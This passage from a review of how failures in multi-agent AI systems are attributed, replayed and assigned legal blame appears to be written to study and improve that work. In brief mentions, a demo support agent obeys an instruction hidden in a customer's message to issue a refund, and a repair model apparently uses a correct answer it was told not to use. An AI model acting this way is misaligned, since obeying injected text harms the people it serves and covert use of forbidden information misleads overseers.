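When two steps cause a failure only together, Shah divides the credit with Shapley values. The players are now steps, and v(S) is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent decides the others again. One of Shah's tests uses an artificial model in which the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when resampled. This gives:

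- v(neither step kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
- v(one step kept) = 0.3
- v(both kept) = 1

Each step's Shapley value is ½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455. The two values add up to 0.91, the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. Resampling one step at a time would give 0.91 for the first step, because the second changes with it, and 0.7 for the second. Those effects add up to 1.61, so they count much of the failure twice. Shah's software estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps, and about 0 for a step that had no influence.

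In Shah's other test, a three-step artificial model, the software correctly picked the middle step. These two tests are the only validation, and they show that the calculation works when the run follows a simple known model, but not how well it locates mistakes made by real language models. In a separate demonstration, a support agent obeys an instruction, hidden in a customer's message, to issue a refund, but the demonstration uses imitation tools and has no independent answer to check against.

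### What other methods change and run again

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits what the orchestrator tells the other agents. A failed run often contains several attempts at the task, each with a new plan, so the method first splits the run at the points where the orchestrator replanned. For each attempt, it uses a language model to guess what went wrong and rewrite either the plan or one instruction. It then restores a saved checkpoint and runs all the agents from there, three times for each edit.

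In the main experiments, all with GPT-4o, 17.6% of the continued runs succeeded on the two sets of tasks from Who&When, 27.5% on an easier set of research questions, and 49.0% on maths problems. There were no placebo re-runs, so some of these successes might have happened without the edits. This is a particular concern for the maths problems, because the system had solved about 91% of them at the first attempt, and a fair number of its failures may have been bad luck that another attempt would have fixed.

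Ma and colleagues count a guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If a run would recover by itself 30% of the time, a useless edit would pass this test about 22% of the time. On the Who&When tasks, around 16% of guesses passed.

Another 58% to 67% of the guesses on those tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. In one case, the orchestrator told the web agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, edits to the orchestrator's messages could solve three of the inconclusive cases. A repair can therefore fail because the agent lacks an ability, even when the guess about the mistake is right.

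*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) changes single steps in one agent's work. A language model writes up to three replacements for each step, and the step scores 1 if any of them turns failure into success. The method keeps the successful replacement that changes the fewest words. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%) on four sets of tasks.

Much of this figure is based on predictions. The method reliably reruns the later steps only for programming problems, where it can execute the code. For web and medical questions, a language model predicts whether the changed run would succeed, as judges do in imagined removal. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each of these two sets by hand and judged about 91% of the web repairs and about 86% of the medical repairs correct.

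The model that wrote the replacements could also see the correct answer to the task, though it was told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on the web questions and 6 on the medical ones, so some of the repairs probably did use it. On a set of school maths problems, the method's detailed logging lowered accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%, and the repairs only brought it back to 88.1%.

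Scoring a step by its best result out of three also favours positive findings. If a run had a 20% chance of succeeding after an irrelevant replacement, at least one of three runs would succeed 49% of the time. Averaging the results and comparing that average with a placebo's avoids this problem.

*AgenTracer* (2025) uses replay to prepare training data. According to Shah, it replaces an action in a failed run with a correct one and checks the result. It also inserts faults into runs to create more examples in which the fault's location is known. A small model trained on these examples then diagnoses new failed runs by reading them. The model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%, and its feedback improved the agent systems MetaGPT and MaAS by 4.8% to 14.2%.

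### A benchmark scored by replay

ReplayRCA uses replay to compare the models that make the diagnoses. The failed runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office with customers, orders, refunds, stock and internal documents. The tasks contain traps such as an outdated policy beside the current one, or a product recall that a later memo extends to another batch. Software checks the final refunds, cancellations, stock and emails against the right answer, so no language model judges the outcome.

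Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were unlikely to disappear on a second try. Small language models made 792 first attempts at the tasks. After each clean failure, the same model tried the task twice more from the beginning, and the failure stayed in the pool if at least one of those attempts also failed. The researchers then restored each remaining run to its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and let it continue five times unchanged. They dropped any failure that recovered more than once, which left 62 calibrated failures.

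Of the 13 diagnosing models, Grok 4.7 had the highest average gain, at 51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The results show that these models can often find a useful correction, but not which model is best. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained another 15.2 points when the researchers raised it.

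GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it could choose any step to act at, and 28.1 when Canale and Soulis forced it to act at the last step. Always naming the last step can do very well on some labelled benchmarks, but a model that has to repair the run does much worse when limited to that step. The 17.1-point drop comes from one model, and its interval runs from 6 to 28 points.

A model's agreement with other models about where a mistake occurred also did not reliably predict how well it could repair the mistake. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models, the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth by gain. The correlation between agreement and gain was only 0.43.

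In a second experiment, five models supervised runs live. Before each irreversible action, the supervising model could let it proceed or replace it, and it could intervene once per run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points live, compared with 45.2 after the fact on the same failures. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake. None of the three other models that took part in both experiments showed a clear difference, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

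The choice of failures limits how far these results apply. Two-thirds of the 62 failures came from one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger model, 210 attempts produced three failures that repeated, and all three mostly disappeared on replay. Stronger agents' failures may be harder to repair, or just harder to reproduce.

### Why a repair need not undo the original cause

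In the late-delivery refunds example, corrections at steps 34 and 43 both improved the result. Canale and Soulis give a simpler case, in which an agent fails to read the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Correcting either step repairs the run, so both corrections count as fully successful in replay, although the trouble began at step 5.

The later correction works because it supplies the result that the earlier steps should have produced. On the claims desk, someone who knows the right payment can correct a wrong draft, whatever caused the error. If the cause was a stale document index, the next claim will be wrong again. Replay tests only whether a change would have fixed this run, so for a lasting repair the engineer has to trace the error to the index and test a fresh index on other claims.

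A diagnosing model may not need to understand a mistake to suggest a useful correction. In 17 of the ReplayRCA failures, the agent had never opened an image that the task depended on, and an instruction to open one often helped. Two of the diagnosing models couldn't process images, yet they did about as well as the others on the tasks with images.

Ma and colleagues also found that some failures could be repaired by any one of several edits, which is one reason they don't score DoVer against a single labelled step. When they reviewed 29 of the Who&When traces, they considered the labelled step uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had tried more than one approach, each with its own mistake.

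Replay can also miss a cause. If the failure had more than one sufficient cause, as with the claims desk's two outdated policies, correcting only one gives a gain of 0. A poor replacement can hide a cause too. In the table of proposals for the refund run, looking up one order at step 34 gave a gain of 60 points and looking up another gave 20, though with five runs each the difference could be chance. A gain of 0 therefore shows only that the change the engineer tried did not help.

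An engineer can look for the origin of a failure by starting from a correction that works and then testing earlier ones. The earliest step whose correction clearly improves the outcome is the closest match to Zhang and colleagues' decisive step. The effects of early corrections are harder to measure because the agent has more of the task left in which to recover or make a new mistake.

### When the restored run differs from the original

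All these results assume that the restored run is in the state the original run had reached. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this assumption in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states partway through tasks and compared restored runs with the live run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation.

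Copies restored from the snapshots behaved differently from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened even though each copy had the same digital fingerprint as the saved state, and the five copies of each state behaved identically to one another.

The snapshots had left out the position of the random number generator. A computer produces random numbers as a fixed sequence from a starting value, or seed. The live run had already used part of that sequence before the snapshot, but the restored copies started again from the beginning, so they had the same tool failures as one another and different ones from the live run. Once the researchers also saved and restored the position, all 24 states matched.

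The copies could all agree and still be wrong, so comparing them is a poor test of a snapshot. Shared conditions also affect placebo re-runs, because five continuations that all meet the same tool failures provide less information about the average chance of success than five independent ones would.

The final grade was the same in every case because the program retried failed tool calls, so checking only the grade would have missed the problem. An agent run by a language model might change its plan after a failed call, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test that.

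Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, studied 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, payment, music and other apps. They ran the recorded code again without changing it, twice under each of two settings. One used the settings that the original runs had declared, and the other also reset the random number generator before every interaction. The number of faithful replays depended on what they compared:

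| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

The gap of 26 runs in the first row shrinks to 4 in the second because most of the mismatches were in the printed expiry details of login tokens. One run was too slow to finish under either setting. These text differences may be harmless when software reruns recorded code, but a language model reads the text and could act differently because of it.

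Two replays can also pass every check in the table and still differ in ways that appear later. Liu and Lu asked both replays in one such pair to send a password reset code. The replays printed the same reply but stored different codes, because their random number generators were in different positions. Aligning the generators removed the difference.

The same two replays also differed in their login tokens. In one replay, the current token was identical to an earlier one, so logging out cancelled both, and a later attempt to add a playlist failed. In the other, the tokens were different and the attempt succeeded. The database comparison had not covered the list of cancelled tokens. An engineer who tested the same correction in both replays could get opposite results.

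This is one pair from an old version of AppWorld, so it doesn't show how often hidden differences matter. A small check of 12 cases in another environment found none. Liu and Lu also did not test any repairs, and it is still unknown whether better replays would change which diagnostic method looks best.

### A reporting standard and its limits

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard for anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history. The evidence should come from continuing the same agent from a restored state, with that part of the history removed, replaced or attributed to a different source. The alternative is a method that someone has already validated against such tests. They name four kinds of change:

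- Correct the errors in the history.
- Keep the text identical but attribute it to someone else, such as a user in place of the agent itself.
- Substitute a harmless history of the same length, as a placebo.
- Insert a controlled error where none occurred.

The report should also include a "replay certificate", a measurement of how closely a restored run with an unedited history matches the original. A claim about exactly what would have happened in one run requires identical behaviour when the random numbers are the same. For a claim about success rates, restored and live runs need only succeed about equally often, within a margin the researchers chose beforehand.

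Liu and Lu advise researchers to state which data they compared and at what moment, to report unfinished replays as unknown, and to save the state before any grading software runs. In ten of the AppWorld replays, the grading changed which database the export program read from, so faithful replays looked faulty.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no certificate in the reports on DoVer, CausalFlow or Causal Agent Replay. ReplayRCA comes closer because, before each intervention, it repeats all the earlier actions and confirms that every observation is identical. Its environment has no randomness of its own. This is a strong check, but it is only this easy in a simulated environment.

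An engineer may not need to meet this standard to compare two corrections. If both start from the same restored state, the comparison is fair even when that state differs slightly from the original. The engineer does need the certificate to claim that a correction would have saved the run that failed.

Editing only the history can also produce a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose a payment agent has already sent $900 and the engineer changes the agent's record to $400. The bank's record still shows $900, and the agent may stop to investigate the discrepancy. This test measures the direct effect of what the agent reads. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the engineer has to restore the run to a point before the payment.

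Exact replay may be impossible with a model that another company hosts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to one hosted model, and none of four comparable pairs of replies matched. A model on a server they controlled reproduced all 34 replies. The hosted sample is tiny, but the result fits what Bjarnason and colleagues found. An engineer can still compare success rates over repeated runs, as long as the company hasn't changed or withdrawn the model since the failure.

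Outside services are harder to replay. In their survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) rank replay as the strongest evidence of what a step contributed, but warn that a text record can't restore hidden state, irreversible operations or services that change. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. For the claims desk, an engineer could replace the bank with an imitation and play back the weather service's recorded answers. The recordings work only as long as the changed run sends the same queries. If the corrected agent asks about a different date, the engineer has to query the live service, which may have revised its data, or invent an answer.

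People can't return to an earlier state, so a clerk who has learned that a claim went wrong will read the corrected draft more carefully than before. Another clerk could read it without that knowledge, but may be stricter or more lenient than the first. The engineer could instead randomly choose which future claims get corrected drafts, without telling the clerks which ones were chosen. That would show how much the correction helps on average, but not what the first clerk would have done with the original claim.

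## People in the graph, blame and liability

In the claims desk's equations, the clerk's approval is an input from outside the model. That is enough to work out whether her approval caused a wrong payment, but not whether she deserves blame for it. Blame also depends on what she knew, how much time she had to check, whether she had the authority to stop the payment, and what duties others had given her.

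### What a person's node leaves out

We can add some of these facts to the model. For claims where the draft is wrong and the checker misses the error, let the clerk's decision be:

A = 1 − (R × V × F)

- R is 1 if the clerk reads the file. This depends on her, but also on the manager who decides how many files she gets.
- V is 1 if the error is visible in what she receives. The vendor that designed the audit summary controls this.
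- F is 1 if the company's rules let her refuse a payment.

She refuses only if all three equal 1. Suppose the manager assigned more files than anyone could read, and the vendor's summary left out the policy's date. The manager can truthfully say that more reading time would not have revealed that the policy was outdated, and the vendor that nobody would have read the date. She would still have approved if only one fault had been corrected, so the approval is overdetermined, like the draft based on two outdated policies. Someone who tests one change at a time would therefore clear both the manager and the vendor.

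Managers, vendors and the companies that deploy a network also affect many runs at once. Suppose 8% of 10,000 claims carry an error past the checker, and the clerk would catch half of those errors by reading the claims. A manager's quota that prevents this reading leads to 400 extra wrong payments, while the clerk's approval of one claim leads to at most one. An investigator who builds the graph from a single trace will find the clerk but miss the manager, who set the quota months earlier and sent no message during the run.

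### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility that a person could expect an action to have, given what the person believed beforehand:

blame = Σ Pr(s) × (degree of responsibility in situation s)

The sum covers every situation s that the person considered possible, and Pr(s) is how likely the person thought it was.

A clerk approves a claim unread, believing that the checker misses an error in 2% of cases. In those cases her approval has responsibility 1, because a refusal would have prevented the wrong payment. In the other 98% no wrong payment goes out, so her responsibility is 0. Her blame is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02. If she had believed the figure was 8%, her blame would be 0.08, even though her action and the wrong payment would be the same.

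The definition uses her beliefs at the moment she approved. Once the payment has gone wrong, everyone knows that her approval made the difference, and it is easy to judge her as if she had known it too.

An investigator still has to choose which beliefs to use. If the clerk believed the figure was 2% only because she never opened a monthly report that gave it as 8%, it seems fair to use the 8% she should have believed. But if she relied on the engineer's test with planted errors, which wrongly gave 2%, her belief was reasonable. It would then make more sense to ask whether the engineer should have realised that planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones.

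The score also compares approving with refusing, although refusing every claim unread would leave every customer unpaid. Reading the file is a more realistic alternative. Beckers discusses a measure by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner that compares the probability of the bad outcome under two actions. If reading would catch half the errors, the clerk's score is 0.08 − 0.04 = 0.04. Their approach can also reduce the score when the better action would have been burdensome, such as spending an hour on each small claim.

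### Beckers's rival definition

Besides control and causation, Beckers requires the agent to have believed that it could have avoided responsibility. To make this condition precise, he asks whether the agent believed that another available action would have done one of these things:

- made the outcome less likely; or
- left the outcome equally likely, but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

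Beckers includes being a cause in his definition of responsibility to handle cases such as a firing squad of ten, where each member is certain that the others will shoot. No single shot changes the probability of death, so nobody is responsible under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach. Beckers considers this unacceptable, and under his definition, every member whose shot caused the death is responsible.

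He puts the probability of the outcome first because of another example. A man can turn on one of two switches connected to a bomb, and believes there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the other, which would set off the bomb by itself. If he turns on his own switch, the explosion is certain. Because of the wiring, turning it on would be a cause of the explosion only if the other switch stayed off, which has a probability of 40%. Leaving it off would be a cause if the other switch were on, which has a probability of 60%. If the man cared only about not being a cause, he would turn on his switch and make the explosion certain.

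For one clerk with the power to refuse, Beckers's definition and Chockler and Halpern's give similar answers, but they disagree when nothing goes wrong. A clerk who approves a correct draft without reading it still has a blame score of 0.02 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, because the score depends only on her beliefs and her action. Under Beckers's definition, she isn't responsible for a wrong payment, because there wasn't one. The blame score would be more useful to a manager who wants to stop unread approvals, but a customer who wants an explanation for a loss needs a definition closer to Beckers's, because it requires a cause.

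The definitions also treat redundant approvals differently. Suppose two clerks approve every claim, either approval is enough, and each is sure that the other will approve. Both know that 8% of cases carry an error past the checker. In those cases each approval has a responsibility of 1/2, so each clerk's blame is 0.04. Beckers measures the degree of responsibility as:

degree = (increase in the chance of the outcome) + α × (increase in the chance of causing it)

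Both increases are relative to the best alternative. Each clerk's degree is 0 + α × 0.08, where α is a weight that he leaves open. Both clerks are therefore responsible, but the definition doesn't determine how much.

Beckers also rejects the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition of a cause. Suppose one agent prepares a wrong payment, a second agent never sends it, and a third sends its own wrong payment only because the second did nothing. The Halpern–Pearl definition counts the preparation as part of a cause, although no agent used it. Beckers's alternative, which adds a counterfactual condition to the NESS test, doesn't count the preparation. Excluding it seems right, and the difference matters when a trace contains a lot of unused work.

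His definition works less well for careless ignorance. A clerk who sincerely believes that the checker never misses anything thinks the chance of a wrong payment is zero whatever she does. Under his definition she isn't responsible, even if she believes this because she never asked.

Beckers offers some evidence that his degrees of responsibility match ordinary judgments. In studies he cites, when an outcome required the actions of two people, participants held the one who acted out of character more responsible. So if two clerks must both approve, people would blame a usually careful clerk more for one unread approval than they would blame a colleague who never reads anything. His definition accounts for this, since the careful clerk could expect the result to depend on her.

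### Dividing responsibility between a person and a model

Some methods divide a group's blame with the Shapley value. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that this can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to the task. If two equally careful reviewers each miss errors on 1% of claims, but one handles 90% of the claims, that reviewer gets nine times as much blame as the other. Dividing blame this way is sensible for predicting where errors will occur but poor for deciding who was careless. They also object to measuring blame only by actual probabilities, because an AI system should meet a standard of caution even when caution would have made no difference.

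Their own model compares two policies. Under policy a, an AI model decides alone when it is confident and asks a person when it is not. Under policy a′, a person decides everything. The blameworthiness of choosing a is:

δ = max{0, P(error under a) − P(error under a′)}

They then multiply δ by a discount between 0 and 1 that reflects how much cheaper decisions have become. If people alone would make wrong payments on 5% of claims and the AI system does so on 8%, δ is 0.03, and a discount of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.015. Whoever applies the model chooses the size of the discount. A company could therefore reduce its blame by saving money, even though its customers bear the extra errors.

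For a single error, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin ask whether a person deciding alone would also have made it, and whether the AI asked for help. They tested this on pneumonia diagnosis with a set of 5,863 chest X-rays. A small neural network served as the AI and a stronger one, ResNet-18, stood in for the doctor, so no human took part.

| Would the "doctor" alone have made the error? | Did the AI ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors |
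|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The person who decided | 2 |
| Yes | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 83 |
| No | No | The AI and the designer of the rule for asking | 73 |

The method assigns 156 of the 158 errors to the AI and its designer. In 83 of them, asking the doctor would not have helped, because the doctor would have made the same mistake. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin defend this by arguing that the AI should always consider whether a person could help. That is a reasonable rule for judging a design, but it departs from the idea that someone is responsible for an outcome only if they caused it.

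A more practical problem is that the rule for cases where the AI asks for help lets the designer shift responsibility to the doctor. The AI asks when its estimated probability of pneumonia falls between two limits that the designer sets. If the designer widens the limits until the AI asks about every image, the doctor becomes responsible for every remaining error, regardless of how long they had to look.

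The overall scores in the two case studies also don't follow the definition of δ. For the X-rays, the score is the drop in F1 (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) from 0.896 to 0.831. In the other study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The agreement between the resulting grades and the official ones was 0.478, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin report the blameworthiness as 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. This compares the system with perfect agreement, but their definition requires comparing it with human graders alone.

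### Who is responsible, in which sense and for what

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and separate the possible meanings of each part. The actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence can be a decision, an action or an omission, by a machine or by people, or it can be a consequence of any of these. "Responsible" has four main senses:

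- **Causal.** The actor was a cause of the occurrence, according to the NESS test.
- **Role.** The actor had a task, a moral duty or a legal duty concerning it.
- **Liability.** The actor can face a legal penalty or have to pay compensation.
- **Moral.** The actor caused it voluntarily, could in practice have done otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Holding the actor to account also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

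Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can cause outcomes and have tasks, but can't be legally responsible, because no legal system treats them as persons, or morally responsible, because they can't choose to act differently. Beckers counts any action that results from a program running correctly as under the AI's control. His definition may help an AI system choose its actions, but it doesn't identify anyone who can compensate the customer.

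On the claims desk, a map of this kind could look as follows:

| Actor | Occurrence | Senses that may apply | Fact that decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking agent | Missed the error | Causal, task | Whether checking this kind of error was its task |
| Clerk | Approved unread | Causal, role, moral | Whether she had time to read and reason to expect errors |
| Manager | Set the quota | Causal, role, moral | Whether the manager knew that nobody could read so many files |
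| Vendor | Left the policy date out of the summary | Causal, role | Whether the contract or the law required the date |
| Company | Wrong payment | Causal, liability | Whether it breached a duty to the customer |

The paper's example is an invented collision at sea. A remote operator sees that a crewless ship is on a collision course, but loses the connection before she can steer it away. The ship switches to autonomous control. In heavy rain and with salt covering its poorly maintained cameras, its software fails to identify the other vessel in time, and several people die. The causal map includes the operator's failure to send a signal among its omissions, but she isn't morally responsible for it because she could not have sent one. The map directs attention to whoever should have maintained the cameras and whoever judged the software safe.

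The map doesn't show how much responsibility each actor bears. Porter and colleagues deliberately don't weigh causes against each other, and the NESS test can identify many of them. The map is most useful for checking people's duties. Porter and colleagues suggest that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. For example, an order to read every file and also approve 200 an hour fails at least two of these criteria.

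### Many hands and the nearest human

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Defining blame as expected responsibility can produce this problem. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and five reviewers must all approve a draft before a payment goes out. Each approves without reading, believing that each of the others would independently catch 80% of errors. By each reviewer's estimate, the chance that a draft is wrong and gets past the other four is 0.10 × 0.2⁴ = 0.00016, which is that reviewer's blame score. The five scores add up to only 0.0008, but wrong payments go out on 10% of claims because nobody reads the drafts. Adding more such reviewers would lower each score further without preventing any wrong payments. The person to question here is whoever designed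 a process with five approvals and never checked whether the reviewers were reading.

Blame can also fall mostly on one person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls the person nearest to a failure a *moral crumple zone*, because that person absorbs the blame for a wider system as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Porter and colleagues describe a legal version, the "liability sink", where the nearest person is also the easiest to sue. Their example is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was held criminally liable, although engineering failures at the company were well documented.

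Business leaders disagree about who should answer for an AI system's mistakes. Wharton Human-AI Research and the consultancy GBK Collective produced the survey behind Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, it covered more than 1,000 business leaders. About a quarter said the employee using the AI should answer for a consequential error, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

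Some of this disagreement may be about meaning. People who name the employee may be thinking of who made the mistake, while those who name the risk team may be thinking of whose job it was to prevent it. But many companies don't seem to have considered the matter. In Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on the study, study co-author Jeremy Korst says senior leaders' most common answer was that they had never thought about it. The report also says that 48% of managers let AI do work but require a person to approve it before it takes effect. Those approvers are in the clerk's position, and many may not know whether their employer would hold them responsible.

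What a company calls its AI can also shift blame. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* cites a Boston University study of managers. Among those whose organisations had formally adopted AI agents, describing the AI as an employee instead of a tool reduced the share of accountability assigned to the manager by about 9 percentage points and raised the AI system's share by about 8. The AI can't pay compensation or change the process, so calling it an employee makes it less clear who should do these things.

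Executives interviewed in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* prefer to hold accountable whoever has authority over the process. One proposes that every AI workflow have a named owner with the power to suspend it, which would have helped on the desk with five reviewers. But most of the executives work for software companies, and one argues that the organisation deploying an agent must be accountable for its use. Vendors have an obvious interest in that view, and it shouldn't excuse a vendor whose summary hides the information a reviewer needs.

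### What courts need from a causal map

A customer who sues for negligence in a common-law country has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the duty covers. Courts may then have to divide the compensation among several defendants. A causal graph can help with three parts of this process.

The test for *factual cause* is usually whether the harm would have occurred but for the breach. If the manager's breach was to set an impossible quota, the court asks what would have happened under a reasonable quota, not without a manager. Civil courts usually require proof that careful conduct would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If reading catches 40% of errors of a certain kind, it would prevent 400 out of 1,000 such payments, but the customer may still fail to prove that it would have caught this particular error. An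 average effect can therefore be large and well established without proving causation in a particular case.

*Foreseeability* depends on what the defendant knew or should have known. A common approach in American law limits liability to harms within the risks that made the conduct careless. A later act by someone else doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if that act was itself one of those risks. A vendor that sells a summary for busy clerks to approve would find it hard to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a clerk approving it unread, especially since Anthropic has published figures on how rarely reviewers stop a dangerous command. Message graphs contain almost no evidence of what a defendant knew or should have known, so an investigator also needs test reports, warnings and contracts.

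*Apportionment* means deciding who pays how much. Shapley values can serve as shares of a sum, unlike degrees of responsibility, but they measure contribution, not carelessness. Courts can also avoid dividing the sum when they decide the customer's claim, by making each defendant liable for all of it and leaving the defendants to settle the shares among themselves.

### California's AB 316 and the case for traceability

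California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Anita Srinivasan's post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*.

Srinivasan argues that the law assumes a single AI system with an identifiable developer. In a network, an agent from company X may hand work to an agent from company Y, which calls one from company Z, even though no person chose that combination. She objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the defence. The wording she quotes most naturally means that all three do, since each developed or used an AI system. The larger gap is that each company can still argue that another's agent caused the harm, and the customer has no record to counter that argument.

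Older doctrines don't fit well either. Rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, while an orchestrating agent may choose them during the run. An employer's liability for its workers depends on someone having authorised the work, and a company may not know which agents acted for it. Srinivasan therefore proposes three legal requirements:

- Every handoff between agents produces a log entry with the agent's identity and developer, the instructions it received and the output it produced.
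- Every agent has a verifiable identity that links it to its developer.
- Legislators set rules for dividing liability between companies. One option is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is primarily responsible unless it proves otherwise.

She points out that much of the technology exists. The OpenTelemetry project has published standard formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and the American standards agency NIST began work on agent identity in February 2026.

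The case for logging is strong, because without a record nobody can list the companies involved. But a log of handoffs is only a message graph, so it can miss influence through a shared folder or a shared base model. Even with a complete trace of what the agents wrote, the automatic methods tested on Who&When often identify the wrong step. To test a company's account by replay, a court would need saved states as well as messages. Several companies would also hold logs containing customers' private information, so a law would need to limit access and storage.

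The proposed presumption gives the customer someone to sue and the orchestrator's developer a reason to choose its partners carefully. But if the orchestrator sent a clear request to a reputable agent that returned an outdated policy, its developer would have to prove another company's mistake, perhaps from records that only the other company holds. The presumption would be fairer if the law also gave the developer access to those records.

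### The Operational Agency Graph

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a graph designed for courts. It has separate kinds of node for individuals, for organisations and for AI agents. AI agents can't be liable, so the purpose of their nodes is to trace fault back to people and companies. An investigator examines three features of each agent:

- its goals, as a substitute for evidence of intent;
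- its ability to predict harm, as a substitute for foresight;
- its safeguards, as a substitute for a standard of care.

Each arrow has a direction, a label for the kind of influence, and a weight for its legal importance, such as heavy, moderate or light.

In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends, and CreatorBot launches other agents that copy protected material. The arrow from the developer to CreatorBot is heavy because the developer had rewarded it for collecting data quickly, ignored tests that predicted the copying and installed a weak filter. The arrow from the user is light if the request was innocent, but heavy if the user knew about the weakness and told CreatorBot to bypass a competitor's access restrictions. Both versions have arrows between the same nodes, and much of the difference lies in what the user knew and intended, as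 with the clerk who believed 2% or 8%.

The graph is a useful checklist for gathering evidence, but the weights are judgments made without a fixed method. Mukherjee and Chang accept this and leave the weighing to the judge or jury. They suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, while a pattern of ignored warnings would justify a heavy one. But a single weight then covers both how much an action affected the outcome and how blameworthy it was. A company that ignored ten warnings about a filter could get a heavy weight even if a better filter would have let the same material through.

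Mukherjee and Chang's analysis of a real accident shows how hindsight can enter the weights. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi's software misclassified the impact as a side collision and began pulling over, dragging her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang argue convincingly that a safer design was available, because Waymo had documented that its cars brake to a full stop after a collision. But they also call Cruise's knowledge of the fault "undeniable", citing its investigation and recall after the accident. These show what Cruise knew afterwards, but a court would need earlier evidence to establish what it should have foreseen, such as test results or the obvious danger of moving a car after a serious collision, which they also mention.

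They name only Cruise and its driving system as the key nodes. This is enough for a claim about the software's design, since a car that stayed still would not have dragged anyone. But the human driver was also a but-for cause of the dragging, so a court dividing the compensation would need a node for that driver too.
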